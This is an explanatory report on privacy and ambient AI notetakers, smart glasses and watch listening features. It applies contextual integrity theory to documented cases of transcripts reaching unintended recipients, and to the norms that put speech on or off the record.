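# Contextual Integrity and Ambient AI Assistants: Deciding What to Record and Share

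## Ambient assistants and privacy as appropriate information flow

An ambient assistant is an AI system that listens or watches continuously, or throughout a meeting, instead of waiting for commands. It transcribes speech, condenses the transcript into notes and often shares them. Some of the speech comes from bystanders, people who do not use the assistant and may not know it is there. Much of the speech consists of remarks that nobody expected to see in writing.

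Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that applies to such cases. Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, set it out in a 2004 law review article and a 2010 book. Under this theory, an information flow (the passing of information about someone from a sender to a recipient) respects privacy when it follows the norms of the social context the information came from.

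### The devices and their spread

Meeting bots join a video call as visible participants. The Fireflies.ai notetaker, for example, appears in the attendee list under its own name. Botless notetakers such as Granola capture audio on the user's own device and do not appear in the call. The Next Web's *People are quietly recording every conversation they have with AI* explains that Granola records through the device's microphone, so the other participants see no icon and get no automated warning. Pendants such as Friend hang a microphone around the wearer's neck, and smart glasses add a camera. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses are supposed to wait for a spoken wake phrase, but a Reddit user noticed them recording conversations without it. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed this. Clinical scribes such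 as Abridge listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record.

The Apple Watch recently gained two features that listen to conversations. Live Rewind shows a transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech when the wearer double-presses a button. Siri Recap listens all day, or at times and places the wearer chooses, and writes summaries. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Siri Recap sends condensed text to Apple's cloud and gives people nearby no cue that it is listening. Both features are off by default and were still in beta at the start of December 2026.

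For *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) wore the watch over a holiday weekend with Siri Recap running constantly. The feature summarized his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. In a café, it summarized a barista's conversations with other customers, including personal details that Cox had not consciously heard. Apple says in its documentation that the feature prioritizes conversations the wearer takes part in. Cox's test shows that this filter can fail badly, but not how often, because he was one reporter testing beta software on its most permissive setting.

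Reporting from July 2026 describes people in the technology industry who already record much of their private lives. The Wall Street Journal's *This Conversation Is Being Recorded. They All Are* includes the line "Gone are the days of any interaction being private by default." One founder told the newspaper that she records first dates and sends the transcripts to the chatbot Claude for feedback, and The Next Web adds that others record therapy sessions, doctor's visits and dinners with friends without telling anyone. These anecdotes come from enthusiasts in one industry. Even in the same circles, some people still expect privacy and now put a refusal to be recorded in their Zoom display names, as Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* notes.

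### From capture to reuse

Six decisions determine what happens to a spoken remark: whether to capture the sound, transcribe it, keep the result, summarize it, send it to someone, and reuse it later for another purpose. The software, the user, or the company that chose the default settings may make these decisions.

A product can limit data strictly at one step and loosely at the next. Apple states that its listening features do not create or store audio recordings and that they delete raw audio after processing. However, the watch's transcripts and summaries, which are what matter for the barista, stay in the Siri app and sync between devices with end-to-end encryption.

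Notetaker companies and employers already disagree about sending transcripts. In Platformer's *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss*, Granola's chief executive, Chris Pedregal, explains why he turns down companies that ask for them. On reuse, the plaintiffs in a July 2026 class action allege that Granola trains AI models on captured conversations by default. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) points out that Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model once training is complete. Training on a transcript may therefore be irreversible, even if the user later deletes the transcript.

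### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to address surveillance in public places. Older accounts of privacy offered little help there, because a person in the street seems to have given up any claim against being seen. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) borrows the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres, each with its own principles, and describes two types of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a given context. For example, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) notes that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go afterwards.

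Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) gives the norms a more exact form. A context is a structured social setting, such as healthcare or education, with characteristic activities, roles, norms and purposes. An informational norm within it has five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may flow.

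The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. One such principle is confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on. Others are reciprocity, need, legal compulsion, notice and sale. Consent is also just one possible condition among many.

An evaluator needs a value for all five parameters. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, cites two large survey experiments that support the view that people interpret a description of a data practice in different ways when it omits a parameter. She also warns against thinking of contexts as places. This matters for Siri Recap, which a wearer can set to run only at home or only at work. A location setting cannot separate a therapy session from talk about dinner when both happen in the same house.

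The theory's test has two steps. The evaluator first compares the new flow with the existing norm. If the actors, the type of information or the transmission principle has changed, the flow is a "prima facie" violation, which means the evaluator presumes it is wrong. The evaluator then drops that presumption if the new flow is morally better than the old practice. To judge this, Nissenbaum has the evaluator consider the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and then the purposes of the context itself.

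Medicine shows why she adds those purposes. Patients who fear that their records will reach an employer may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their own health and other people's. So the purposes of healthcare support medical confidentiality. They also support letting a doctor report an infectious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes. Weighing the patient's interests against everyone else's might lead to the same results, but it would leave out the purposes of healthcare, which are the reason for them.

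Nissenbaum concedes that the test is conservative. She favors established norms because she thinks they reflect a settled compromise among many interests, and she anticipates the objection that they may only be habits that suit the powerful. She hopes the second step will expose such cases. The test therefore depends heavily on that step, which offers no procedure for weighing considerations against each other. She also acknowledges that people disagree about what a context is for.

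### A remark about a colleague's illness

Suppose Ana tells her manager in a private call that their colleague Ben has started treatment for kidney disease and cannot work late shifts next month. The manager runs a botless notetaker, which transcribes the call and emails a summary to the team, as it does after every meeting.

| Parameter | Ana's remark | The emailed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ben | Ben |
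| Sender | Ana, a colleague | The notetaker, acting for the manager |
| Recipient | The manager | Everyone on the team |
| Information type | Ben's health and his availability | Ben's health and his availability |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, because the manager needs it to plan shifts | Automatic circulation after every call |

The subject and information type are the same in both columns, so a filter that checked only for sensitive topics would treat the two flows alike. But the sender, recipient and transmission principle all differ, so the summary fails the first step.

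At the second step, the evaluator considers what the workplace needs. The team has to plan around the late shifts, but it can do that without the diagnosis. Ben may lose standing or opportunities once everyone knows. Other employees who see this will hesitate to tell a manager about an illness, and managers will then plan with worse information. The presumption against circulating the diagnosis therefore holds. A line saying that next month's late shifts need cover would serve the team just as well and would probably pass.

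The same test applies to Ana's remark. If Ben told her about his illness as a friend and in confidence, the breach began when she mentioned it, before the notetaker did anything.

### Recording before anyone reads

Recording a conversation may affect people's privacy even if the transcript is never emailed or opened. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. Defenders of the cameras argue that any passer-by can already see the people there. She replies that the camera changes a transmission principle, reciprocity, because the people on film can no longer see who is watching them.

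The same reasoning applies to speech. A person who makes a remark in conversation can usually see who is listening, and expects them to remember it roughly and for a while. A recording instead gives one party a lasting, searchable text. If the software processes speech in the cloud, a company also receives the remark. Ana spoke under one transmission principle and the notetaker captured her remark under another, which is enough to make the capture itself a prima facie violation.

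Nissenbaum explicitly denies that every collection of data violates privacy. A lecturer who expects students to record the class, for example, has no complaint when they do. Live Rewind is a harder case because it holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer and transcribes them only if the wearer presses the button. It is unsettled whether a device that captures sound and then discards it counts as a recipient. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records that researchers at a June 2026 meeting on contextual integrity were still debating how non-human systems fit among the theory's parameters.

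Later steps in the chain raise other problems for the five parameters. A company can train a model on transcripts it already holds without passing the information to a new recipient, so the list of senders and recipients may stay the same. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". Software could also infer from a month of meeting notes that Ben is ill, although nobody said so, and it is unclear whether the norms for the notes also cover that inference.

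### Secrecy, consent and data minimization

Nissenbaum holds that an appropriate flow of information involves no loss of privacy. A landlord expects to see a tenant's finances, for example, so on her account the tenant loses no privacy by showing them. If privacy instead meant secrecy, every useful flow would reduce it, and a notetaker would always trade privacy for convenience. Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan disagreed with Nissenbaum at the 2026 symposium, arguing that many privacy disputes really are about whether to stop a flow. Wushanley suggested that it may be better to accept that privacy constrains sharing and that other goods sometimes justify a loss of privacy.

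The two definitions would probably lead to the same judgment of the doctor who reports an infection, and differ only over whether to call the report a loss of privacy. But the choice of definition has practical effects for an assistant. An assistant that withheld everything would perfectly meet the standard of secrecy, but it would fail a manager who is entitled to know that a shift needs cover.

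Accounts that define privacy as individual control make consent decisive. But in the illness example, Ana and the manager could both agree to the recording without Ben, whom the information is about, having any say. Consent also requires understanding. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer privacy policies cannot fix the consent model, because it assumes that people can grasp every relevant fact when they agree. For *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older adults who had been using a voice assistant, with questions based on each person's usage logs. Participants did not know who could access their data and had trouble telling the device's built-in functions from other companies' apps. Five people are too few to show how common such confusion is, but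 they had some experience with the device, and a bystander to someone else's pendant knows much less.

Data minimization is the principle, found in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, that personal data should be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. In a talk at the 2026 symposium, summarized by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University compared this principle with contextual integrity. A practice satisfies minimization if it is necessary for its purpose, and contextual integrity if it fits the norms of the setting. The two tests can give different results, which Apthorpe illustrated with Discord's age checks and Meta's use of AI to personalize advertising. A notetaker that secretly captured only the sentences it needed for a task list might satisfy minimization and still break the norms of a private call.

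Apthorpe's main point was that companies can exploit both minimization and contextual integrity, but in different ways. Under minimization, a company can define its purpose so broadly that everything becomes necessary. For example, a notetaker meant to provide a complete memory of working life needs every word. Contextual integrity is vulnerable to "context gaming", in which an organization shapes people's expectations or exploits cues in the setting, such as through deceptive interface design, until a questionable flow seems normal. Because these weaknesses barely overlap, Apthorpe recommended using the two frameworks together.

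Language may also change what people expect. The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) makes fun of Apple's documentation for saying that audio "flows into" a buffer on the watch, and never that the watch "records" it. The phrase may simply be an accurate technical description, and there is no evidence that it has changed anyone's expectations.

Habit is probably the greater danger. Once people assume that every meeting has a notetaker, recording a meeting no longer departs from the norm, and the first step of the test stops flagging it. But Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty of the University of Chicago, who interviewed 19 high school students about school software, cautioned that apparent acceptance may only be compliance, since many students have no choice about using the software. Employees whose company records every call are in much the same position. The second step is harder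 to get around because it does not depend on what people expect. If employees stop telling their managers about illness because a notetaker is always running, the recording damages the workplace even if everyone is used to it.

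## Recording and sharing errors at work

The summary that exposed Ben's diagnosis is an invented example, but notetakers have made similar mistakes in real workplaces. In most of the known cases, the software recorded and sent information as configured, but the settings didn't account for people who had left the call or the organization. Five cases are described in enough detail to identify which step failed and which parameter was wrong.

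| Case | Step that failed | Wrong parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A guest receives what investors said after he left their call (2024) | Sending | Recipient |
| A designer receives remarks that someone made about him while muted (reported 2024) | Capture, then sending | Transmission principle, then recipient |
| An employee finds a recording of a layoff meeting on a company server (reported 2024) | Keeping | Recipient |
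| A former physician's notetaker records hospital rounds and emails the invitation list (2024) | Capture, then sending | Recipient and transmission principle |
| A dismissed employee receives what her managers said after she left the call (2025, alleged) | Sending | Recipient |

### The venture capital call

In September 2024, Alex Bilzerian, a researcher and engineer, posted on X about a Zoom meeting with venture capital investors. The transcription service Otter.ai had recorded the call and automatically emailed him the transcript, which continued after he logged off. *AI assistants are ratting you out for badmouthing your coworkers* (Lake, 2024) quotes him describing the extra material as "hours of their private conversations afterward".

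In The Washington Post's *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (2024), Bilzerian added that the investors had discussed their firm's strategic failures and "cooked metrics". The investors apologized profusely when he told them about the email, but he dropped the deal because of what he had read. He would not name them, so their side is missing.

The recording itself may have been acceptable. The investors could have wanted notes of their own discussion, and sending the transcript only to them would not have broken any obvious norm. The leak happened when the software sent the transcript to the person they were negotiating with.

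Otter replied on X that users "have full control over conversation sharing permissions" and could turn off automatic sharing or limit it to people on the same Workspace domain, usually colleagues. Either setting would probably have kept the transcript from Bilzerian. But a considerate host would want to give each guest the notes for only the part of the meeting they attended, and neither setting does that. According to the Post, when a host chose to share with all participants, everyone received the whole recording.

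Hatim Rahman, who studies AI and work at Northwestern University, told the newspaper that users could reasonably assume the software detects when people leave and withholds the rest of the transcript from them. The Post suggested that if someone leaves early, the product could prompt the organizer to confirm before sending that person the full transcript.

Other companies had different rules for sharing. Zoom's AI Companion sent summaries only to the host by default, which would have been enough here if one of the investors was hosting. A Microsoft spokesperson told Lake that people could get a Copilot recording or transcript only if they had been part of the meeting or the organizer approved. As described, that rule would not have helped, because Bilzerian had been part of the meeting and permission for a whole meeting does not separate its first half hour from the rest.

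Several people replied to Bilzerian's post with similar stories. One man wrote that it had just happened to his wife when some people stayed after a grant meeting to discuss it privately and the notetaker sent everything to everyone.

### A muted microphone and a layoff meeting

The Washington Post also interviewed Isaac Naor, a software designer in Los Angeles. After a Zoom meeting, he received an Otter transcript that included things the other participant had said about him while she was muted. She did not know this, and he was too uncomfortable to tell her.

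The woman had muted herself, as people on video calls do to speak privately, and Naor could not hear her, but Otter still recorded her. This probably happened because a user had started the recording by hand. Otter's meeting bot records only the call's audio, so it cannot pick up a muted speaker. But when a user presses record, Otter takes sound from the computer's microphone and speakers, which Zoom's mute button does not affect. Botless notetakers also capture sound on the user's device, so they may have the same problem.

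Will Andre, a cybersecurity consultant, described an error from his earlier career in marketing. The meeting software was set to save a copy of each recording to the company's public server, where he came across a video of his bosses deciding whom to lay off. He pretended he had never seen it. The mistake was storing the recording where the wrong people could open it. Nobody had sent it anywhere, and the error could have happened without AI.

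Transcription makes this kind of mistake more serious. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that text is cheaper to store than video and much easier to search. Andre found the video only by chance, but an employee who searched the server for their own name would have found a transcript at once.

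### The Ontario hospital

In the best-documented case, an Otter notetaker recorded a virtual meeting on September 23, 2024, at which physicians at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, discussed their liver patients. The notetaker's user had stopped working at the hospital 15 months earlier and did not attend. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, an October 27, 2025, letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, explains how this happened, based on the hospital's own report.

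While he worked at the hospital, the physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, contrary to hospital policy. When he left in June 2023, the organizer did not remove him from the recurring invitation, so the meetings stayed on his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device. The software found the link in his calendar, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. The hospital discovered this only when the notetaker emailed the people on the invitation a summary and a link to the transcript.

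The physicians had discussed seven patients. The transcript contained the patients' names, their diagnoses and details of their treatment.

The email's recipient list named 65 current and former hospital staff. The headline of HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients* wrongly describes them as patients. When the hospital asked them to delete the email, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. These figures do not show how many people read the summary.

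Contextual integrity helps explain what went wrong, because it defines senders and recipients by their roles. The hospital had invited a treating physician, but by 2024 he was a member of the public. His invitation still worked, so the notetaker could attend. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, describes the notetaker as the man's agent, which attended although he did not. The company Otter, which had no role in the patients' care, also received the discussion.

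The email poses a slightly different problem because many of its recipients had been at the meeting and already knew what it said. They now had a copy in their mailboxes, where they could forward it or lose control of it. Physicians discuss patients at rounds on the understanding that the discussion serves the patients' care, but automatically emailing that information to an old mailing list follows a different transmission principle.

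The hospital reported the breach on December 17, 2024, almost three months after the meeting, and wrote to five of the patients the same day. The other two had died, so the hospital sent one letter to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's electronic record. It also asked the former physician to have Otter delete the recording, but he did not respond.

In its letter, the commissioner's office told the hospital that it should have contacted Otter itself, and recommended that it now do so. It also recommended that the hospital:

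- delete the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had left, and follow up with any who had received it at an outside address;
- audit its procedure for departing staff, to make sure that they lose access to calendar invitations at once;
- require a virtual lobby for every meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant by hand;
- make clear that staff may use only approved devices for hospital work.

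The audit and the lobby address the incident most directly. A current invitation list would have kept the notetaker out, and a lobby would have given the host a chance to notice it. Some of the hospital's own measures would have done less. It used a firewall to block Otter and similar tools on its premises, but the former physician was not there. It also added AI to its privacy training, but he had already left and would not have received the new version. The training he completed in 2021 and 2022 did not cover AI tools.

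### Cases from 2025 and 2026

A lawsuit in New Jersey describes an error much like the one on the venture capital call. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which Lindsay Waninger, who worked as an environmental scientist at Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services, filed on August 12, 2026. The company dismissed her in a video meeting on February 3, 2025, while the Fireflies.ai notetaker was running. Her colleagues kept talking after she left, and Fireflies gave her a transcript that included this conversation, in which one of them referred to a possible replacement as "[h]opefully a relatively strapping young man". She alleges that the company dismissed her because of her gender.

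According to the complaint, an administrator at the company had turned on Fireflies. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call* cautions that this is the employee's version and that no court has made findings. The wording of the remark may also become an issue, since FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* raises the question of whether a court will admit an AI-generated summary that is not verbatim.

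Other reports give less detail. A Financial Times columnist, writing in The Irish Times (*This meeting is being recorded. Did you know?*, 2026), knows of at least two people who stayed online after a meeting to gossip about how useless another participant was. An AI agent then sent the transcript to everyone who had attended, including that participant. Joe Lazzarotti, an employment lawyer at Jackson Lewis, told Stoller (*AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares*, 2026) that such episodes "create some of the most excruciating problems" he advises on. Neither article names the people involved or gives dates, so it is impossible to tell whether any of these are the same events.

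Job interviews carry a similar risk, because interviewers often compare impressions as soon as the candidate has left. Ashby's *AI Notetaker FAQs* says that the company's hiring notetaker leaves when all the human participants have left, or at the scheduled end if the interview is part of a series. It can therefore record the interviewers' verdict if they stay on the call to talk. That recording may be useful to them, since the verdict is part of the hiring record, and it becomes a leak only if the candidate can open the transcript.

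The cases above all involve calls or meeting software. Clifford Chance warns employers about smart glasses and covert recorders worn as tie clips or carried like credit cards. Errors with these devices would be harder to trace. An investigator can work out who was supposed to hear what on a call from the list of participants and the record of when each one left, but a conversation picked up by a lapel recorder in a corridor has no such records.

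### Leaks that helped the recipient

Bilzerian and Waninger both had good reason to want the information they received. If Bilzerian's account is right, he was about to do business with a firm that falsified its figures. If Waninger's is right, the transcript is evidence of discrimination that she would probably never have seen otherwise. It may seem odd to call either disclosure a privacy violation.

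The theory does not require that conclusion. Both disclosures fail the first step of Nissenbaum's test, because the software sent an outsider what the speakers had said among themselves. But exposing fraud or discrimination counts heavily at the second step and might well justify these disclosures.

A notetaker setting that sends every guest the full transcript, whatever it contains, is much harder to justify. It would also have sent Waninger an honest discussion of her work, or a colleague's medical details. It would not expose misconduct for long either, because managers who learn that the notetaker stays on would have such conversations elsewhere. Automatic sharing is therefore a poor way to hold employers to account, even though it has occasionally done so.

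### Configuration errors and security failures

Nobody broke into a system in any of these cases. Security failures are a separate problem. In *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)*, the researcher bobdahacker (2026) found that any user of the notetaker tl;dv could query 181,874 meeting records from across the service. The company replied in *Our thoughts on the darkreading.com article* that the flaw exposed metadata such as call links and email addresses, but not private recordings or transcripts.

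The two kinds of error need different remedies. A company can fix a security flaw without deciding who ought to see a transcript, because the flaw lets in people nobody meant to admit. Better security would not have helped Bilzerian's investors, whose transcript went where the software was set to send it. Someone has to decide where a transcript should go, and then either build that into the product or leave it to users.

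Leaving the settings to users worked poorly in these cases. The people harmed often could not change them. The seven patients had no access to the former physician's Otter account, and the hospital did not know about it. Even the person who controls a notetaker may not understand it. The woman who muted herself had probably started the recording on her own computer, but did not realize that it would still pick up her voice.

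### Professionals who refuse notetakers

Some people have responded by keeping notetakers out of their meetings. In a July 2026 Associated Press report by Bussewitz, Amy Dufrane, who runs HRCI, an organization that trains and certifies human resources staff, said of notetakers, "I don't think companies should use it at all." Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, discusses nothing substantive until the notetaker is off. He worries that a conversation with a client could lose its legal privilege if the data goes to another company. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that corporate lawyers had begun ejecting notetakers before meetings start.

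Refusing to be recorded can be awkward for people with less authority. Dufrane suggests saying that company policy forbids recording, so that a salesperson who wants to impress a client does not have to be the "bad guy".

People also can't refuse a notetaker unless they know it is there. A host can eject a meeting bot, but not a botless notetaker that only its user knows about. The Financial Times columnist once missed the on-screen alert and learned of a recording only when the transcript arrived by email.

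Lawyers' and human resources staff's work involves confidential matters, so their caution is weak evidence of how most employees feel. Notetakers also benefit the people who use them. Someone who was ill can catch up on a missed meeting, and a transcript can settle who first proposed an idea.

### Whether people speak less freely

The harm in these cases came from disclosure. Recording could also do harm by making people say less when they know a notetaker is running. Rob Bezdjian, who owns a small events business in Salt Lake City, told The Washington Post about a call with potential investors who insisted on using Otter. He left out some details of the business because he did not want his proprietary ideas recorded. The deal did not go through, but it is unknown whether the recording was a reason.

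Surveys suggest that Bezdjian is not unusual, but they are weak evidence. In *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025*, a survey by the notetaker company Fellow.ai, 84% of users said they change how they speak when an AI notetaker is present. Fellow.ai attributes this to growing awareness of confidentiality, but people might also be pronouncing names clearly or repeating a deadline for the notes. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes privacy and security as reasons to choose one notetaker over another.

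*AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated meeting minutes in automotive engineering, asked engineers whether they would agree to have meetings recorded if the recording was deleted after processing and used for nothing else. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 replies averaged 1.59, with a median of 1. When the study asked for reasons against recording, 12 replies mentioned personal or confidential data, four mentioned misuse outside the intended context, and four said that recording inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas.

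The promise of deletion was in effect a transmission principle, and most of the engineers accepted recording under that condition. The researchers did not ask about recording without the promise, so we cannot tell from the survey how much it mattered. Since respondents named their own objections, others may have shared the worry about open discussion without writing it down.

Stoller reports a study of recorded meetings by Read AI, a company that makes an AI assistant, and the organizational behavior expert Rebecca Hinds. They found that staff without management roles spoke nearly as much as managers, and that women participated 9% more than men. If recording causes this, it may make meetings fairer, but teams may choose to record the meetings where they expect everyone to contribute. People can also talk a lot and still avoid the subject that matters, so the result is compatible with a loss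 of candor.

Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* reports a similar worry among executives, that indiscriminate recording stifles important conversations. This is the opinion of a consulting firm and the people it talks to. Better evidence would come from comparing what similar groups say with and without a notetaker, ideally on a topic where candor is risky.

Some loss of candor may be welcome. Lazzarotti wants employees to understand that a recorded meeting is more like a written document than a private conversation. A manager who understood this might not make remarks about strapping young men, but might also stop giving frank warnings about a failing project. A survey that measures only whether people hold back cannot distinguish between these effects.

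### How often errors happen

This evidence consists of anecdotes, one lawsuit and one breach report, so it can't establish the error rate per meeting. Journalists also choose the anecdotes because they are embarrassing. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, files the Post's article and the Ontario letter under a single incident, so counting its entries would not help either.

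The number of recorded meetings is somewhat clearer. The Irish Times gives figures from Roam, a virtual office software company with just over 22,000 users. In January 2026, those users recorded an average of 22% of their online calls, up from 12% a year earlier. Korn Ferry says eight in ten firms record meetings, which is compatible with Roam's figure because a firm counts even if it records only a few of its calls. If Roam's users made about as many calls as the year before and the error rate stayed the same, their number of errors would have nearly doubled.

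Many errors probably never become known. The hospital found out because the notetaker emailed hospital staff. Naor and Andre kept quiet about what they saw, and the people they overheard may still not know.

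## What puts speech on or off the record

The investors who kept talking after Alex Bilzerian left their call would probably have described that part of it as off the record. But that phrase would have been too ambiguous for their notetaker to follow, because they may have wanted no recording at all or a recording that only they could open. "Off the record" can mean any of at least four restrictions, each a different transmission principle.

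| Restriction | Transmission principle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do not record | People present may hear and remember the remark, provided that nobody captures it | A board switches off transcription before a private discussion |
| Record but do not attribute | Anyone may pass on the content, provided that nobody reveals who said it | A guest repeats an argument from a seminar without naming the speaker |
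| Keep but do not circulate | Someone may hold the record, provided that only certain people can open it | A council locks away the recording of its closed session |
| Do not use for another purpose | The holder may use the record for one agreed task | A secretary records a meeting only to draft the minutes |

One restriction does not imply the others. Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026) warns that companies may later rely on meeting summaries in performance evaluations, contract negotiations and internal investigations. Limiting who receives the notes would not prevent this if a manager already has them.

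People in the same meeting can also face different restrictions. The *Recording Transcription Policy* of IRI, a membership organization, forbids members to record meetings, even for personal use. Staff may record them, but only to prepare minutes.

### Journalists' levels of attribution

Journalists have had to define these terms because their sources' jobs may depend on them. The US State Department's ground rules for interviews, now in a web archive, set out four levels:

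- On the record, the reporter may quote the official by name and title.
- On background, the reporter may quote the official but attributes the words to, for example, a "State Department official".
- On deep background, the reporter may not quote or identify the source in any way.
- Off the record, the reporter may use nothing in the story.

Even this official text is confusing, because it allows a reporter to use deep background "to help present the story" and then forbids using any of it in the story. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has published the same wording.

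Definitions also differ between institutions. The Associated Press defines off-the-record information as information that reporters cannot use for publication. The *NYU Journalism Handbook for Students* (Penenberg, 2020) lets a reporter publish it after confirming it with another source who does not impose the same condition. Sources often mean something looser. In *How to navigate off-the-record requests* (2017), a journalist who regularly asks sources what they mean lists four common answers. In three of them, the reporter may use the material as long as the source stays anonymous.

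An assistant that deleted everything after the words "off the record" would often do more than the speaker wanted. *Best Practices*, a guide to anonymous sources, advises reporters to avoid the phrase and describe the terms in plain language. An assistant could likewise ask whether to stop recording, leave out the speaker's name or keep the remark from certain people.

None of the journalists' levels forbids taking notes. Penenberg tells reporters to mark their notes so they can see later what was on the record. The levels are meant for a professional who hears everything and then limits what she does with it, so they don't show how to treat a speaker who doesn't want to be recorded.

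Their default also suits meetings poorly. Penenberg treats every conversation with a reporter as on the record unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. This is reasonable when people know they are talking to a reporter, but someone chatting with a colleague has not accepted that condition, even if a notetaker is running.

### The Chatham House Rule

Chatham House, a think tank in London, created its Rule in 1927 to give speakers anonymity. Participants may use and share what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. People sometimes mistake this for a promise of secrecy. In Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, "off the record" is a stricter option for meetings where the Rule does not protect speakers enough.

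The Rule can cover a whole meeting or only part of one. Chatham House wants participants to know from the outset which parts it covers, and to have the agreement in writing. Organizers should read the Rule aloud or send it out in advance, and anyone may ask at any stage whether it applies. These practices would also help an assistant, which could read the terms in the invitation instead of guessing them from the conversation.

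To follow the Rule, a notetaker would have to remove the speaker labels, any names and employers mentioned in the remarks, and the attendee list, since the Rule also protects people who never spoke. Even then, readers may be able to identify a speaker. The Moscow Times' *Oops McFaul Outed in Government Transcript of Off the Record Call* describes a State Department transcript that replaced the officials' names with labels such as "Senior State Department Official One". The department also edited the moderator's introductions, but the published document still revealed that one speaker was the diplomat Michael McFaul. In a team of six people, the subject of a remark may be enough for a reader to work out who made it.

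### Minutes and closed sessions

Minute-takers leave out most of what they hear. ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), guidance from a professional body for company secretaries, says that the purpose of minutes is to record "what was done, not what was said", with enough context to show that the board acted properly. USENIX's *Comments on Legal Requirements for Meeting Minutes* quotes similar advice from *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used American manual of meeting procedure. Minute-takers include a remark only if they have a reason to, whereas an AI notetaker's transcript includes every remark unless somebody removes it.

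ICSA would normally have the minutes name people who present a paper, take on a task, declare a conflict of interest or ask the secretary to note their dissent. It would name others sparingly, partly because a board is collectively responsible for its decisions. One respondent to its consultation said that directors who expect to see their names may stop asking experts to explain a report in simple terms. ICSA also tolerates the phrase "not for the minutes" because it considers the phrase too common to oppose, although a purist would object that a board should not discuss such matters at all.

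*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia, advises boards to keep untested ideas out of the minutes. Directors sometimes argue for a view they reject in order to test it, and a transcript would attribute that view to them. The statement also suggests switching off AI transcription for private discussions and legal advice, and disabling the automatic distribution of summaries.

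Companies often treat the raw material for minutes as temporary. The law firm Freshfields relays professional guidance that it may be best to destroy the secretary's notes once the chair has signed the minutes. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI Tools in the Boardroom* (2026) extends this to AI-generated material, unless the company must keep it for an investigation, a lawsuit or a similar reason.

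The Illinois General Assembly's *Minutes; right to speak*, a section of the state's open meetings law, requires public bodies to make a verbatim audio or video recording of every closed meeting, but only written minutes of open ones. The recording of a closed meeting stays secret, and the body's officials may consult it only on the body's premises with another official present. The body may destroy the recording after 18 months if it has approved both the destruction and the written minutes. About every six months, it must review whether the minutes of closed meetings still need to be confidential.

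Some public bodies record closed meetings because the public cannot watch them. Ombudsman Ontario's *Minutes* recommends that municipalities in the province do so too. When the ombudsman investigated a closed committee meeting in Hamilton, attendees could not give details of the discussion, and their accounts did not always match. A notetaker cannot rely on the word "closed" alone, because it may need to switch off in a company boardroom but must record and restrict access in a closed Illinois council meeting.

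### Cues an assistant could use

When nobody has set the terms in advance, an assistant has to infer them from what happens in the meeting.

| Cue | Audible? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | Yes | High that the speaker wants a limit, low on which one and for how long |
| Participant leaving | Sometimes, but call software logs it | High that the audience has changed, lower that the talk is now private |
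| Agenda ending | Yes, if the chair announces it | High when announced, otherwise low |
| Change of topic | Yes | Low |
| Lowered voice | Yes, but lost in a transcript | Low on its own |
| Side conversation | Partly | Moderate, with frequent errors |
| Lawyer or doctor speaking | Rarely, without a list of roles | High as a reason for caution, low on whether the remark is professional advice |

An explicit request to go off the record is the best of these cues, but people may forget to say when they are back on it. The phrase "off the record" can also occur without any request, as when someone reports what a client told them off the record. When an assistant hears the phrase, it could reasonably hold the passage back and ask.

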